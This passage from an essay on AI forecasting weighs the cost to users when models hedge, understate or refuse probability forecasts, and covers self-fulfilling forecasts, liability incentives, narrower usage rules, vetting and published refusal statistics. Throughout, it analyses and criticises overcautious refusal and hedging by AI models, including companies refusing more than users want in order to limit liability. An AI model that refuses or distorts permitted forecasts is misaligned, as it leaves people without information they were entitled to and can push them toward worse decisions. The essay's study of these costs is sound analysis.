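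If the true probability is 5 percent and a hedging model forecasts 20, the owner spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, which wastes 5. If the true probability is 15 percent and a model that tends to avoid predicting harm forecasts 8, the owner saves 10 but takes on an expected loss of 15, and is again 5 worse off. Although the two errors cost the owner the same amount, the first adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score and the second adds 0.0049. If the true probability is 30 percent and the model forecasts 40, the error costs this owner nothing, because both probabilities lead to the same decision.

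Other owners have other thresholds, and across all of them the Brier score does measure something practical. Take a loss of 1 and a protection cost t. When the true probability is p and the model reports a higher number q, the only owners who make a mistake are those with t between p and q, and each of them wastes t − p. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average waste is

∫ (t − p) dt, from p to q, = (q − p)² / 2

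which is half the Brier penalty. The result is the same when q is too low. A model's average score therefore describes its value to a broad public, and can say little about its value to people who all face a low threshold, as they do with cancer or floods.

No such formula exists for the loss from a refusal, because it depends on what the user does next. Suppose the owner faces many storms, half with a true probability of 5 percent and half with 15 percent.

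| What the owner relies on | Cost at 5% | Cost at 15% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Hedged forecasts of 20% and 27% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forecasts of 3% and 8%, which understate the risk | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Refusal, then always protecting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal, then never protecting | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Refusal, then a source that mixes up the two kinds of storm | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

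An owner who takes the hedged forecasts at face value gains no more from them than from a refusal. But hedged forecasts, unlike refusals, can be recalibrated. An owner who kept records could learn that a forecast of 20 means 5 and a forecast of 27 means 15, and so recover the whole loss. A refusal costs the owner 2.5 per storm if they fall back on a fixed habit and 5 if they turn to the bad source. If another good forecast is easy to find, the owner loses only a little time. A refusal would save money if the model were the source that mixed up the storms.

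The argument for refusing is stronger when the model forecasts badly and the user has another good source. A patient with a doctor nearby loses little if the model refuses, but someone deciding whether to leave a city before a possible attack may have no other source. In the tests described earlier, some models were most likely to refuse questions about Taiwan, war and pandemics.

### Correct forecasts that cause damage

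A published forecast can bring about the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of q leads some depositors to withdraw their money, which raises the chance to

0.05 + 0.5q

A forecast of 5 percent then turns out too low, because publishing it raises the true probability to 7.5 percent. The only forecast that stays accurate after depositors read it is 10 percent, the solution to q = 0.05 + 0.5q. A model that published it would be perfectly calibrated but would have doubled the risk. If depositors reacted more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the calibrated forecast would be 50 percent. No test of calibration can detect this kind of harm, because the forecasts match the observed frequencies.

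A forecast can also make the event it predicts less likely. If flood warnings lead people to strengthen the levees, floods may follow forecasts of 30 percent only 15 percent of the time, and the forecaster will look alarmist even though the warnings helped. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, a forecaster can in principle publish an election forecast that accounts for voters' reaction to it and is still right, but the forecaster has to know how strongly voters will react.

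How much a forecast can affect its own outcome depends on who receives it. A depositor who asks one analyst about a bank has no effect on the bank. A chatbot that gives the same forecast to millions of people is closer to a newspaper, so its developer can't treat each answer as a private conversation. The concern applies to bank runs, shortages and perhaps close elections, but not to weather, sports or most questions about foreign politics, where the people asking can't affect the outcome.

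Defenders of restrictions can also argue that readers trust a precise number more than they should. A model that writes "37 percent" may only have generated a plausible figure, and few readers know its track record. But replacing the number with words, such as the "fair chance" that President Kennedy's advisers gave the Bay of Pigs invasion, only hides the problem. Officials who set an evacuation threshold or a vaccine budget need a probability, and if the model won't give one, they will infer one from its tone.

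### Liability

Whoever benefits from a forecast usually doesn't bear the legal risk of providing it. In the example above, accurate forecasts save each owner an average of 2.5 per storm, but the model's provider earns only the subscription fee. If one forecast goes badly wrong, the provider may face a lawsuit and a news story, whereas nobody sues over a forecast they never received. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore refuse or hedge more than its users would want, as intelligence analysts may do when they expect blame.

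Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers to shift responsibility to the user. If courts accept these disclaimers, liability is a weaker reason to refuse to answer. But the disclaimers may be bad for users, who take on the risk along with the answer.

### Narrower restrictions

The simplest alternative to refusing is to give the probability with its basis and its limits. Alexander's trial of a commercial forecasting system provides an example. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes and cost $8. It gave a probability of 7 percent, the main reasons, 212 sources (more than anyone is likely to read) and a warning that poor data on colds might make the result impossible to measure. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and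 a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, though all three could be wrong.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing whether people do better when a model gives them forecasts than when it doesn't. In the experiment, 991 people could consult an assistant while making forecasts. Some got GPT-4 with instructions for good forecasting, others got GPT-4 with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group got a weaker model that would not give numerical predictions. Both GPT-4 groups forecast roughly a quarter more accurately than the control group. Even the assistant with bad instructions helped, which counts against the fear that people will simply copy a model's mistakes. But the control model was also less capable, so the gain can't all be attributed to the numerical predictions,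 and the questions had no personal stakes.

Restricting only named uses is already common. Anthropic once prohibited political content in general but later replaced that ban with rules against deceptive or disruptive uses, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports. OpenAI had moved in the same direction by 2025, when it wrote in its Spec that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Such rules are harder to enforce than a ban on a topic, because a forecast looks the same whatever the user plans to do with it. A company has to rely on patterns across many requests, such as thousands of near-identical messages to voters.

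Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of how well its models distinguish harmful election requests from legitimate ones. The company wrote 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for help with campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 percent). In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the figures were 94 and 90 percent. The results show that a model can refuse harmful election requests and still answer legitimate ones, at least on prompts its developer wrote. Anthropic doesn't mention any forecasting questions among the prompts.

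Companies have begun to vet users for access to subjects where the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders in August 2026, and Anthropic runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI can also grant individual partners exceptions to its usage policies. An epidemiologist whose questions about outbreaks keep triggering a biology filter might benefit from such a program, but neither company has described one for forecasting or reported whether approved users get better forecasts. Vetting also favors large institutions over students and local journalists, and a forecast loses value while its user waits for approval.

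Publishing refusal and calibration figures by subject would not restrict forecasts, and it would let outsiders see how much the other rules impair them. The election test is a partial precedent, since it reports errors in both directions on a named subject. A version for forecasting would pose harmless questions about wars, epidemics, elections and markets, count the refusals, and later compare the stated probabilities with the outcomes. If a model refuses none of 300 harmless questions on a subject, its true refusal rate there is probably below 1 percent. For calibration, waiting for the outcomes is a bigger obstacle than gathering enough questions. With 100 resolved questions forecast at about 20 percent, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4 points, which is small enough to reveal that a model understates the probability of war by 10 points but not by 3.

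No company appears to have published such a table. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Spec in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Users would learn more about those limits from a record of past forecasts than from a standard disclaimer. The figures should cover the chat app as well as the API. Outsiders should also write some of the questions, since a developer who writes them all can pick ones its model already answers.
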